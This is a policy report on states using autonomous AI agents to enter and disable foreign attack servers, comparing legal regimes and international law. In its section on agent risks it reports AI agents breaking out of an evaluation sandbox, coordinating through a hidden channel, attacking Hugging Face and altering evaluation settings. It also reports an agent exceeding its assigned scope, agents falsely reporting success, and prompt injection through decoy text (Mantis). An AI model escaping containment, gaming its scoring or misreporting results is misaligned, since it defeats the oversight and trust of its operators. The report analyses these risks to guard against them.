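American officials may have considered automatic retaliation before HACCS. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind to the journalist James Bamford in an interview that *Wired* published in August 2014. Snowden said the software would look for patterns of foreign cyberattacks in internet traffic and block the attacks automatically. He said it could also strike back at the apparent source with no person involved.

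The NSA declined to comment, and no published document seems to confirm that the programme could do this or that anyone switched it on. Snowden's account is therefore evidence that a knowledgeable insider believed such a capability existed or was coming, but it does not prove that he was right.

Snowden's main objection was that attack traffic often appears to come from innocent countries. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, and the American system might then hit a Russian hospital. Relays make this a routine problem even when the attacker is not trying to frame anyone. His second objection was that software can pick out attacks only by analysing everyone's traffic, which in the United States would mean intercepting private communications without a warrant. Japan's argument over domestic monitoring is about much the same issue.

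HACCS avoids part of the first problem. MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, would have acted on where traffic seemed to come from. A HACCS agent would look for the malware on the device and stop only that. If the address was misleading, the agent would at worst reach a machine where it found nothing or a hijacked one that needed cleaning. But by then it would already have entered the hospital's network, and the hospital or its government might not distinguish a careful intruder from any other.

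### What AI agents could do by late 2026

When DARPA launched HACCS, one of the hardest things it asked of an agent was to move through an unfamiliar network by itself. AI models have since made this much easier. Ee, Rosen and colleagues write in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that models went from almost no success on expert-level security challenges to meaningful success rates within months. The ten break-ins by Balassone and colleagues' agents fit this pattern, as do the two models that solved the AI Security Institute's hardest exercise.

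The experiment closest to HACCS studied a threat from attackers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, guided by an AI model, that spread by itself through a test network of Linux, Windows and smaller connected devices. It ran its model on the computers it had taken over. The worm worked out how to attack each machine as it went, whereas HACCS contractors were to prepare a thousand methods of entry in advance. The experiment offers no evidence that anyone could make such a program safe enough to release on purpose.

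Governments are still interested in such software. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the American cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to promote AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". "Disruption" presumably includes action on other people's machines, though the wording allows a good deal of human control.

Most measured results in defence come from systems that the defender owns or has permission to change. The best-known example is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. In the semifinal in August 2024, the entrants' systems found 22 flaws that the organisers had planted in five projects and repaired 15 of them. They also found one real, previously unknown flaw. In the 2025 final, the finalists' systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a repair, according to ACTION,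 a research institute that supported one of the teams. That team's entry combined more than 60 specialised agents.

Other projects train agents to respond to an intruder. In an example from Fisher's talk, agents in DARPA's CASTLE programme detect the attack tool Cobalt Strike on one workstation, block remote logins from others and start an investigation of the email server. Britain's defence ministry has paid for similar work on military vehicles and other equipment, under the slogan "Full Auto". Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025) reports that several of the resulting ideas were ready for use, but as support for human defenders.

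These results carry over poorly to entering a stranger's server. A company that runs an agent in its own network can list its machines. It has backups, it has consented to the risk, and its staff will complain within minutes if their email stops. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge could run a program's own tests to check whether a repair had broken anything. The defenders in the Osaka case cannot run such a test on the command server, because none of them knows everything the machine is supposed to do.

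The scores also don't account for damage to other machines. If an exercise counts only completed attacks, an agent can crash three other machines on the way to its goal and still get full marks. Taking over the defenders' management software, as the agents of Balassone and colleagues usually did, was a good result for a simulated attacker. A police agent that did the same to a hosting company would gain control of every customer's machine in order to delete one program.

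To judge whether an agent is fit for this work, a government would have to measure how often the agent damages something, enters a machine outside its orders or falsely reports success. No published test seems to measure all of these on realistic copies of other people's servers.

### Exceeding the assigned scope

An agent's scope is the set of machines it may enter and the things it may do there. Operators usually describe the scope in the agent's instructions, along with the goal, and the two can conflict. Suppose officials tell an AI agent to stop the malicious program on one command server. The agent deletes the program, but a second server abroad reinstalls it a minute later. A file on the first server contains login details for the second. Using them would be the obvious way to finish the job, but neither the Oversight Commission nor the foreign minister had considered letting the agent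 enter the second server.

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a large attack with no enemy involved. OpenAI was testing them in a cybersecurity evaluation, and they were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The independent evaluator METR, which published its investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI has also reported that five agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

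This test gave powerful models some reason to pursue a high score, and a police operation would be set up differently. But OpenAI's isolation failed even though it is one of the most experienced developers of such agents, so it would be unwise to assume that a government agency's would hold. The message board is especially worrying for operations against botnets, where hundreds of agents might work at once, because an operator who watches each agent separately could miss what they are doing together.

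The usual remedy is to enforce the scope outside the model, with a separate gateway that can refuse any connection except to the approved address and cut off access when the approval expires. This would stop the agent from connecting directly to the second server, but not necessarily from logging in to it from the first, because the government's gateway does not control traffic between the two. HACCS contractors would have faced the same problem, which DARPA called "lateral movement boxing". They were to build the limits into the agent and prove that the limits worked. Nobody seems to know how to give a comparable proof for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers instead of written rules.

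### Misreading an unfamiliar system

An agent can also misunderstand what it finds while staying within its scope. Suppose it sees a program on a rented server that contacts 300 addresses every morning, sends each a short message and records the replies. The program could be a tool that controls a botnet, or it could be a hospital's old appointment reminder system with a name that doesn't make its purpose clear. An experienced administrator might ask a colleague, but an agent that has to finish before the server disappears can ask for help only if its operators have given it a way to stop and report that it is unsure.

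In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed Claude Code's safeguards and used it to carry out much of a spying campaign. According to Anthropic, the agent often overstated its findings, sometimes claiming to have obtained login details that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Models have improved since, and spies can tolerate a false report because they check it and try again. If police used such an agent, a false report of success could leave a command server running while officials moved on to the next one, and a false finding of malware could lead the agent to delete something that a hospital needs.

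Designers can avoid some of these problems. An agent can copy whatever it is about to change, make the smallest change first and check the effect from outside. DARPA's demand that entry be safe even on a misidentified device likewise allows for errors. Allowing for errors is harder with the deletion itself, because its safety depends on what the deleted program was for.

### Obeying text on the attacker's server

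Unlike ordinary programs, agents built on language models are vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection, in which the model follows an instruction that someone has hidden in a file. This can happen because the model receives its orders, the contents of files and the replies from other computers all as text, and it may fail to tell the orders from the rest.

Most research on planting such text where a hacking agent will read it has come from people who want to stop attackers. Heckel (2024) set AI agents to break into practice machines and found that text planted on the machines could disrupt the agents' work. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that hides instructions in the replies of decoy services. In experiments, Mantis defeated automated attacks by language models more than 95% of the time, either by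 keeping the agent busy or by leading it to compromise the attacker's own computer. The models tested are now old, and developers have worked to make newer ones more resistant to planted instructions.

When a government's AI agent enters a criminal's server, the criminal becomes the defender, with control of every file on the machine and time to prepare. The criminal might leave a note claiming that another team has already removed the program, give a clinic's address as that of the "real" command server, or persuade the agent to reveal which other servers the police are investigating. The agent could then report the criminal's false information to its operators.

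Officials can reduce the danger by using separate software to read files and to delete programs. A language model reads the files and can only fill in a form, for example with the name and fingerprint of a suspected program. Conventional software then compares the fingerprint with the one in the approved request and deletes the program if they match. Planted text could still lead the model to miss the program, but could not easily make the system act against a clinic. However, a system that can delete only what officials had already identified cannot respond to a new version of the malware, and coping with new situations is much of the reason for using a language model.

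### Dependence on suppliers

A government can lose access to an AI system without being attacked. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic at first limited access to IT companies and certain financial institutions. In June the US government suspended access to models of this class under an export control directive. Iida told Kyodo that the suspension had affected work in Japan to scan key government systems for weaknesses, The Star reported. He did not say how long the interruption lasted or how many systems were involved.

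A pause in scanning leaves a weakness open for longer, but a pause halfway through an operation on a foreign server could be worse. An agent might stop a program that other services depend on, then lose its connection to the model before it can restart them. The suspension also came from an ally and had nothing to do with Japan's conduct, which suggests that good relations with the supplier's government are only a partial safeguard.

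Japan would also depend on the supplier in less obvious ways. The supplier can replace a model with a newer version, and officials can then no longer rely much on the tests they ran on the old one. The model's safeguards may block a request to enter a server, because the supplier cannot easily tell a police officer from a criminal claiming to be one. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may be able to see which servers Japan is about to enter.

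Iida's warning against reliance on one model implies using several suppliers, which would help if one company had an outage but would help less if an export order covered a whole class of American models. The government could instead download a model and run it on its own machines, where no supplier could switch it off. Heckel found in 2024 that downloadable models matched a leading commercial one in simple attacks on known flaws, but this does not show that they would be as good at the harder task of leaving everything else on a server undisturbed. Attackers lose less by choosing a downloadable model. The experimental worm needed no commercial AI service, so no supplier could have suspended it.

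Whichever model officials use, the agent needs a safe way to fail when a connection drops. An ordinary program on the government's side could keep a list of the agent's changes and undo any unfinished ones without the model. If the connection to the server is lost, the program may be unable to undo them, and someone will have to telephone the hosting company.

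## What other governments permit

Japanese police normally need approval from an independent commission, which the Diet created for this purpose, before they enter a server abroad. Other governments have mostly relied on existing institutions. In the United States, a judge approves the FBI's operations, and the president or the defense secretary approves the military's. Germany's new law appears to let its federal police enter most servers without approval from outside the police.

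### The United States

The FBI needs a warrant from a federal judge to delete a program from someone's computer. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge approve remote searches of infected computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, cleaning up a single botnet could have required applications in dozens of districts. The rule also covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means, so the FBI may enter a machine before learning that it is abroad. When the FBI knows that a server is in another country, it usually works with the authorities there, as it did against the Emotet botnet. The judge hears only the government's side, but warrants expire, so the FBI had to return to court repeatedly to finish removing the PlugX malware.

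No judge takes part in approving US military operations. Ichida, drawing on a 2017 article by James McGhee, writes that offensive cyber operations need the approval of the defense secretary or the president, and that waiting for it may waste vital time. McGhee proposed delegating authority to lower levels. In 2018 President Trump signed a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, that reportedly let the defense secretary approve more operations without lengthy consultation between departments. The Pentagon must tell the armed services committees of Congress about certain sensitive operations within 48 hours, so outside review comes after the operation.

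The American military has used this freedom under its "defend forward" doctrine, which means disrupting threats on the adversary's territory. The doctrine dates from 2018 and remained central under President Biden, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025). The paper also describes Japan's new approach as aligned with American doctrine. American forces also run "hunt forward" operations, in which they install detection equipment in other countries to gather intelligence on attackers. The host government invites them, so these operations avoid entering a foreign machine without consent.

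The current national strategy, the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), is more openly aggressive. In it, published on 6 March, the administration promises to use "the full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and to stop adversaries before they breach American networks. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy also mentions cyber forces' part in the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It is harder to judge how much has changed in practice. The strategy is seven pages long and does not specify who must approve an operation. Each of its six pillars mirrors earlier policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

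### Letting companies strike back

The strategy's promise to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks" drew the most attention. PYMNTS (2026) pointed out that the strategy does not explain what companies would do, and that Trump was expected to sign an executive order about it. The administration issued an order on cybercrime on the same day as the strategy, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). However, there is no public sign that any order has since allowed companies to enter attackers' servers.

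An executive order alone probably could not let companies hit back at attackers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims who want to retaliate. In *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the plan to require legal and regulatory changes. "Disrupt" can also mean milder steps that companies can already take, such as closing criminals' accounts, sharing evidence with the police, or seeking a court order, as Microsoft did to take control of No-IP's domains and to disable TrickBot's servers.

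Members of Congress have tried to go further. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let a victim enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack, after notifying the FBI. It did not pass. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed a bill to have the president issue letters of marque against foreign cybercriminals. Governments once gave such letters to private ships to let them attack enemy vessels. The bill does not appear to have become law.

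Supporters point out that companies run most of the networks under attack, often see an intrusion first, and employ many of the best investigators. The FBI cannot pursue every criminal who rents a server. If attackers knew that any victim might hit back, they would also have to spend more on protecting their own machines.

Opponents reply that a company sees only its own part of an attack. It may correctly trace an intrusion to a server without knowing that a hospital depends on the machine or that an intelligence agency is watching it. An American licence would not protect the company from prosecution in the country where the server is, and that country might hold the United States responsible for what the company did. A company paid for each server it disabled would also have a reason to count doubtful ones.

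Security companies' skill is a good reason to hire them as contractors, but not to let them choose targets. A company could find the server, write the removal command and test it, while the FBI would still have to persuade a judge. This would use the company's knowledge without asking it to weigh a foreign government's reaction. It would not make the number of cases easier to manage, because the FBI and the courts would still have to handle each one.

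### The United Kingdom and the Netherlands

In Britain, "active cyber defence" usually refers to a National Cyber Security Centre programme that protects British organisations, for example by asking hosting companies to remove malicious sites. This is much milder than what the term means in Japan. The National Cyber Force, which combines staff from the armed forces, the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies, carries out Britain's operations against adversaries' systems.

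The force's April 2023 account of its methods, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, commits it to being accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountability means acting within the law, with ministerial approval and outside oversight. Precision concerns the timing and targeting of an operation, and calibration means assessing its likely effects, including the risk of escalation. These principles are reasonable, but the force gives no figures or tests that would let an outsider tell whether an operation met them.

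The same document describes a "doctrine of cognitive effect", under which the force tries to change how adversaries think and behave, for example by making them distrust their own technology. On this view, making a command server unreliable may sometimes be more useful than deleting the program on it. The adversary may never realise there was an operation, which also makes it hard for anyone outside government to count mistakes.

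The foreign and defence secretaries are responsible for Britain's National Cyber Force. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the foreign secretary can authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. When an intelligence agency wants to enter a computer to obtain information, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 normally requires a senior judge to approve the minister's decision as well. An operation that only disables a server may not need the judge's approval. Independent review would then come mainly afterwards, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

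Dutch police work more like the FBI. Since 2019, when investigating serious crime, they have been able to enter a suspect's computer and make data on it inaccessible if a prosecutor orders it and an investigating judge agrees. The Dutch intelligence services need a minister's permission, which an independent commission normally checks before they start.

That advance check became a problem when state-backed hackers moved between servers, because each new server could require a new application. A temporary law in force since July 2024 lets the services add a server to an existing authorisation when the same actor has moved there. A second oversight body supervises the operation as it runs and can order the services to stop. The law covers intelligence gathering, where a mistake does less visible damage than wrongly deleting a program, but it shows that a government can shorten the wait for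 approval without removing people from the decision.

### Germany

German Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt announced in May that the security services should be able to hit back at servers used in attacks. Germany registered about 334,000 cases of cybercrime in 2025, two-thirds of them from abroad or from unknown places (Blackburn, 2026, *Germany plans 'active cyberdefence' as online attacks rise, interior ministry says*). In June, Dobrindt told parliament that the government was switching from investigation to defence (Dobrindt, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*).

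The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the law in November with the governing parties' votes, according to *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved it on 20 November, dpa-AFX reported in *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). After that, a German law needs only the president's signature and publication.

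The details come from the bill the German government (Bundesregierung) introduced in June, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), and the Bundestag may have changed some of them before the vote. The bill gives the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police new powers to forbid someone to operate a dangerous system and to block or redirect its traffic. They can also enter the system without the owner's knowledge and read, delete or alter data connected with the attack, such as malware, log files and stolen files. Digital Watch's *Germany approves draft law expanding cyber defense powers for federal authorities* confirms that the plan covers servers outside Germany.

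Several of the safeguards address problems from earlier operations. Officers must take technical precautions, where possible, to affect only data connected with the attack. When they finish, they must reverse their other changes if this is technically possible and does not defeat the operation's purpose. They must also protect their own tools from misuse. But they may go ahead even if the operation unavoidably affects third parties.

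They need a court order only if the system is private and entering it would let them collect data without the owner's consent. The bill defines a private system as one that a person uses privately and that can hold enough data to reveal important parts of their life. In an urgent case, a senior police official can give the order instead, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

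A family's laptop clearly falls under this rule. A command server that a criminal rents from a hosting company usually would not, so the police could enter it without a judge's approval. They could probably enter a hospital's appointment server in the same way, because the hospital does not use it privately, even though it may hold details of thousands of patients' illnesses. The definition therefore protects a computer owner's privacy better than it protects people who depend on someone else's computer.

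In July the Bundesrat (2026) asked that a court order be required regardless of the system's use, as did the industry association Bitkom (2026). It is unclear whether the final text includes this requirement. A judge might also have missed the hospital, but the police would at least have had to write down what they knew about the machine and its owner.

For private systems, the application and the order must identify the specific connection or device. A court could therefore hardly approve removing a program from every laptop that carries it, as an official might under pre-authorisation. The bill contains no such obstacle for other servers. Its sections on police powers also have no equivalent of Japan's duty to consult the foreign minister, although the BKA's new role is partly limited to serious dangers that it can avert only together with foreign or international authorities.

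The German government plans 264 additional posts at the BKA. It estimates that the office will forbid the operation of a system about 300 times a year and require companies to help with traffic measures about 600 times. These estimates cover orders to companies, not entries into servers. Given these estimates, the milder measures will probably be the usual ones inside Germany, where a company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to €500,000. Entry matters most abroad, where a hosting company can ignore such an order.

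Critics of the law doubt that this is the best use of the money. In a motion in the German Bundestag, they called on the government to abandon powers to hack back, and complained that only 5% of nearly €60 million a year would go to the Federal Office for Information Security, which helps to protect networks. That share roughly matches the bill's own estimates. The criticism has some force if most attacks succeed through known weaknesses, as the British officials found in the autumn.

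Article 26 of Germany's constitution also sets a limit by forbidding acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between peoples. According to *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), a paper from the Bundestag's research service, an operation whose effects stay in cyberspace is unlikely to breach the article. An operation that followed a false trail and caused large-scale physical destruction in an uninvolved country could breach it. Whether officials had tried to rule out a mistake might matter in judging intent. An agency that relied on software to choose the target would therefore have a legal reason to record how people had checked the choice.

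In the same week, the Bundestag passed a separate reform giving the intelligence services similar powers, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). The domestic service can be allowed to redirect or block traffic during cyberattacks and to delete or falsify data stored for an attack. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* reports that the cabinet's August draft would let the foreign service, the BND, disable the infrastructure of state-linked hackers with the approval of an Independent Control Council. The draft would also let the BND counter immediate threats that it discovered during its own operations. DW reported in the summer that the new powers were expected to start in early 2027.

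The civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) argues that averting dangers is primarily a job for the police, and that an agency's technical ability does not give it the legal right to act. The internet industry association eco objects that independent review after an operation cannot replace review before it. Both objections apply more to immediate threats, where the BND would presumably decide for itself, than to operations that the Council must approve first.

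### The powers compared

The table leaves out operations during armed conflict, when other rules apply.

| Who acts | Who approves action against a server abroad | Independent review | Public position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: National Police Agency, or the SDF on the prime minister's order | The Oversight Commission, after consultation with the foreign minister | Before the operation, or afterwards in urgent cases | The government is considering AI and wants people involved in the final decision |
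| United States: FBI | A federal judge, usually with the cooperation of the other country | Before the operation | No announced plan for AI to enter servers |
| United States: armed forces | The defense secretary or the president | No court; Congress learns of some operations afterwards | The strategy promotes AI agents for "defense and disruption" |
| United Kingdom: National Cyber Force | Ministers | Mostly afterwards; a judge approves some warrants in advance | AI in a targeting system that can call on offensive cyber operations |
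| Germany: BKA and Federal Police (June bill) | The police; a court for private systems | Before the operation for private systems, or within three days in urgent cases | Automated analysis of data for detection |
| Germany: BND (August draft) | The Independent Control Council, except apparently for immediate threats | Before most operations | No announced plan for AI to disable servers |
| Netherlands: police | A prosecutor and an investigating judge | Before the operation | Unclear |

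Japan's procedure is among the strictest on paper, because it combines independent approval with a check on foreign relations. The judges who approve FBI operations are at least as independent as the Commission, but they normally deal with computers inside the United States. Japan plans to enter foreign servers without the host country's help. In other countries, armed forces and intelligence agencies carry out the closest equivalent, usually with less outside review beforehand.

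### What governments have announced about AI

The United States has come closest to announcing AI for action against outside servers, since its strategy promises AI agents for disruption as well as defence. Mayer Brown's summary mentions only network defence, which is most of what the strategy proposes for AI. Neither the strategy nor the published commentary on it establishes that an agent may choose or enter a server without a person's approval.

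Britain's position is also ambiguous. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would use AI and other software to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. In one official example, a ship or satellite detects a threat, and an aircraft, a drone or an offensive cyber operation then disables it. AI could therefore help select the target of a cyber operation. The example does not indicate that AI would carry out the operation, and it concerns the battlefield more than criminals' rented servers.

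Japan's general statements go further than its specific plans, which so far concern detection and risk assessment.

German officials have mainly described AI as making attacks worse. The cybersecurity bill requires automated analysis of certain stored records from federal networks, partly to protect privacy, and requires energy companies to send warning signs to the authorities automatically. Its sections on entering servers mention neither AI nor automation. Under the other reform, the domestic intelligence service may use AI to analyse data. eco warned that technical systems might prepare or even trigger state interventions, and asked for clear responsibility and traceable decisions. The concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence that Germany plans to let AI disable a server.

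None of these governments has publicly announced a system that finds, selects and disables foreign servers with no person involved. This is only weak evidence that their armed forces and intelligence agencies don't have one, because the American approval rules are classified, the National Cyber Force keeps most operations covert, and an agency with a working system would have little reason to describe it. Police operations are somewhat easier to assess, since the FBI has to explain its method to a judge and courts often unseal the papers later. If the FBI used an AI agent under a warrant, this would probably become known eventually.

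## What international law says about entering a server abroad

The Oversight Commission, an American judge or a German police chief can make an operation lawful at home, but international law determines whether it is lawful towards the country where the server is. States agreed at the United Nations in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that international law applies to their conduct in cyberspace (Haataja, 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*). They have not agreed on whether it forbids a police officer in Tokyo from logging in to a server in another country.

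Lawyers ask whether the entry breaches an obligation to that country and, if so, whether the circumstances excuse it.

### Whether entry breaches sovereignty

Sovereignty gives a state exclusive authority over its territory. Foreign soldiers who enter without the state's consent violate its sovereignty even if they break nothing. In 1946 the British navy cleared mines from Albanian waters after mines there had damaged two of its ships. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ruled that the operation violated Albania's sovereignty, even though the mines were dangerous.

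Some governments apply the same strict rule to computers. Yamaguchi (2026), an international lawyer at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), compares the published positions in *越境サイバー行動により生じる主権侵害の評価基準*. China's 2021 position counts unauthorised penetration of network systems on a state's territory as a violation. The African Union's 2024 position, adopted for its 55 members, treats "any unauthorized access" by a state the same way. It also rules out police action on foreign territory against unlawful cyber activity originating there, even if the action does no harm. The Union argues that a more permissive rule would in practice benefit only the most powerful states, a concern it takes from the Corfu Channel judgment.

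Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Denmark and the Czech Republic instead judge an operation by its effects. In its 2022 position, Canada holds that an operation with negligible effects does not violate sovereignty, and it applies this to measures that defend against malicious actors. It would probably tolerate an operation that forced someone to reinstall an operating system, but it would object to one that cut an emergency room off from its patients' records.

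The United Kingdom does not treat sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that sovereignty was fundamental but did not create a specific prohibition on cyber operations. On this view, an operation below the level of force is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, mainly the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Britain has since suggested that attacks on energy systems may breach that ban. Most states that have published a position disagree and do treat sovereignty as a separate rule.

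Japan said in 2021 that an operation causing physical damage or loss of function in critical infrastructure may violate sovereignty. Its position does not settle whether a smaller operation could. If Japanese officers deleted one malicious file from a server in Canada, Canada would probably have no legal complaint by its own standard. The same deletion in Kenya would be unlawful under the African Union's position. Neither view binds Japan, but Japan can expect a protest from a government that takes the stricter view.

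Japan's choice of a police law helps it to deny that it is using force, but brings the operation closer to the prohibition on enforcing a state's laws abroad. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by legal experts that binds no state, records disagreement about how much damage violates sovereignty. But its experts agreed that a state may not enforce its laws on another's territory without consent, and they applied this to police who hack into a suspect's computer abroad. Kaido (2025), a lawyer who campaigned against the Japanese bill, cites a commentary on the manual that treats taking over a foreign command server to clear a botnet as a violation.

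Some state practice supports allowing remote action on servers abroad. Canada does not regard such action as law enforcement abroad if its effects there are negligible. In 2019 Norway's supreme court allowed police to obtain a Norwegian company's data from servers abroad, partly because this had little effect on the country where the data was stored. However, that case concerned copying data, and deletion interferes more with the machine.

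The effects test is also harder to apply than it looks. Austria argued in 2024 that even spying can violate sovereignty, because a victim who discovers it may have to shut down the system, clean it and run a temporary replacement. Yamaguchi thinks this argument could support a compromise in which states forbid spying but allow limited action against attack servers. But a company that finds traces of an unknown intruder may be unable to tell whether it was Japanese police or a spy, and may shut down its system either way. Prompt notice from the police would reduce this harm if the company received and believed it.

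Yamaguchi doubts that the two camps will agree, partly because each has practical reasons for its view. States that want to spy or to disable attackers' servers benefit from a threshold of harm, while states with few cyber capabilities benefit from a strict rule. China and Iran also defend the strict rule, although other governments accuse both of breaking it. A government that plans to enter servers in many countries therefore needs a justification that holds even if the entry breaches international law.

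### The possible justifications

Legal analysis usually starts with the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states because states generally follow it and accept it as law. On self-defence, the articles refer to the UN Charter.

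| Justification | Main conditions | Must the attack be attributable to a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (Article 20) | The other state validly agrees, and the operation stays within what it agreed to | No |
| Countermeasure (Articles 22 and 49–54) | The other state has broken international law; the measure presses it to comply, is proportionate to the injury, uses no force and is reversible as far as possible; a demand and notice normally come first, with an exception for urgent measures | The state whose rights the measure infringes must be responsible for a wrongful act, though not necessarily for the attack itself |
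| Necessity (Article 25) | Entry is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril; it does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community; the state that acts did not contribute to the situation | No |
| Self-defence (Article 21; Article 51 of the Charter) | An armed attack occurs; the response is necessary and proportionate; the state reports it to the Security Council | Traditionally yes, but states disagree about attacks by private groups |

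Suppose a criminal group hijacks a server belonging to a furniture exporter in a third country and uses it to attack a power operator in Japan, aiming to extort money. The exporter and its government know nothing about this, and there is no sign that any state directs the group.

**Consent** from the third country's government would be the safest legal basis for entering the server. The government could allow Japanese officers to delete the criminals' program, but that permission would not cover copying the exporter's customer list, because consent excuses only what the government agreed to.

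The exporter's own permission may not be enough. Yamaguchi notes that the strict positions do not make clear who has to authorise access, though the African Union's emphasis on territory suggests that the government must. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets police in one member state access data in another with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it, but this does not cover deleting programs. Consent is easiest to get from a government that answers quickly, but such a government can usually arrange for the server to be switched off, which leaves Japan with less need to enter it.

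**A countermeasure** is an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state presses another to stop breaking the law or to repair the harm. Here the third country has broken no rule. The criminals are private persons, and their acts don't count as the country's own unless, for example, it directs or controls them. If Japan could prove that some other state had hired the group, it could take countermeasures against that state, but this would not excuse a breach of the third country's rights.

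The third country might still be responsible for failing to act. Many governments recognise a duty of due diligence, which a state can breach if it knows that someone is launching attacks from its territory and does not take reasonable steps to stop them. How far this duty applies to cyber operations is disputed. Even if the duty is read broadly, Japan would have to show that the country knew about the server and could have acted. If Japan had reported the server only an hour earlier, it would struggle to show that the country had breached its duty.

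Timing is another problem. Yamaguchi (2025) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* that a countermeasure responds to a wrong that has already happened, whereas Japan wants to act before the damage occurs. If a state planted the malware, Japan might argue that planting it was already unlawful, or rely on an earlier wrong for which that state never made amends. But according to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes a countermeasure bears the risk of being wrong, and a sincere belief that the other side had broken the law does not excuse it.

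**Self-defence** would permit much more, including physical force, but only against an armed attack. To judge whether a cyber operation qualifies, several governments compare its scale and effects with those of physical force. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, is one of very few cases that might qualify. Some states think a long power cut could count as a use of force even without physical damage, but most extortion attempts would fall far short. Sakai (2024), a law professor who briefed the government's expert panel, therefore put self-defence outside the scope of access and neutralisation.

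### Necessity and its limits

Necessity does not depend on anyone's guilt, so it fits the exporter's case better. A well-known precedent is the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. The ship's owners had not attacked Britain, and Liberia was not to blame.

Electricity supply would probably count as an essential interest. The peril also has to be grave. The Dutch government considers inconvenience insufficient, but thinks a complete loss of internet access or a severe shock to the financial markets might be grave enough. Germany and the Czech Republic accept that loss of function in critical infrastructure can qualify without physical damage.

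A threat can be "imminent" before any damage has begun. The Japanese government has given the Diet the example of malware that has not yet activated but regularly contacts its command server, so the attacker could start the attack at any time. Yamaguchi thinks this threat could be imminent. Finding malware in a control system would not be enough if nobody knew what triggers it or what damage it could do.

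The hardest condition to meet is that entry must be the only way to stop the attack. If the exporter's server sends commands directly to the power operator, the operator may be able to block the server's address. The criminals could then switch to another server, but they could also do that after the police deleted their program, so entry is necessary only if it achieves something that blocking cannot.

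The server might direct infected devices in 40 countries to flood the operator's systems with traffic. Blocking the server's address in Japan would not stop the devices abroad from receiving orders. If the operator's filters were failing and neither the exporter nor its government could act in time, deleting the program from the server might be the only way to prevent a power cut. The legal case for deleting it would then be much stronger, although the operation could still fail if the attackers had a spare command server.

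Japan would also have to consider what else the machine does. A short interruption is unlikely to harm an essential interest of the third country if the machine runs only the exporter's old website, but it may do so if the machine also runs a hospital's appointments or a port's customs system. A general belief that the target is "a criminal server" would not be enough to judge that harm.

Poor security could weaken Japan's claim too. Yamaguchi expects other states to criticise a plea of necessity if the attackers used a well-known flaw that an earlier update would have closed. A state's own contribution to the danger rules out the plea only if it was substantial. But if good security practice could have prevented most of the autumn's attacks, as British officials found, this objection will come up often. Even if the plea is valid, Japan may owe the exporter's country compensation for material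 loss.

Another drawback of necessity is that it lets the state in danger judge its own case. *“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* (2020) argues that the plea seems to offer a way round slow attribution, but that its customary form is a problem for the rule of law. The worry is justified, particularly if states use the plea routinely. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that states can rely on necessity only exceptionally, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent programme that enters foreign servers every week. Other governments could also plead necessity against Japan, where hijacked home routers relay attacks on foreign networks.

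### How Japan justifies its powers

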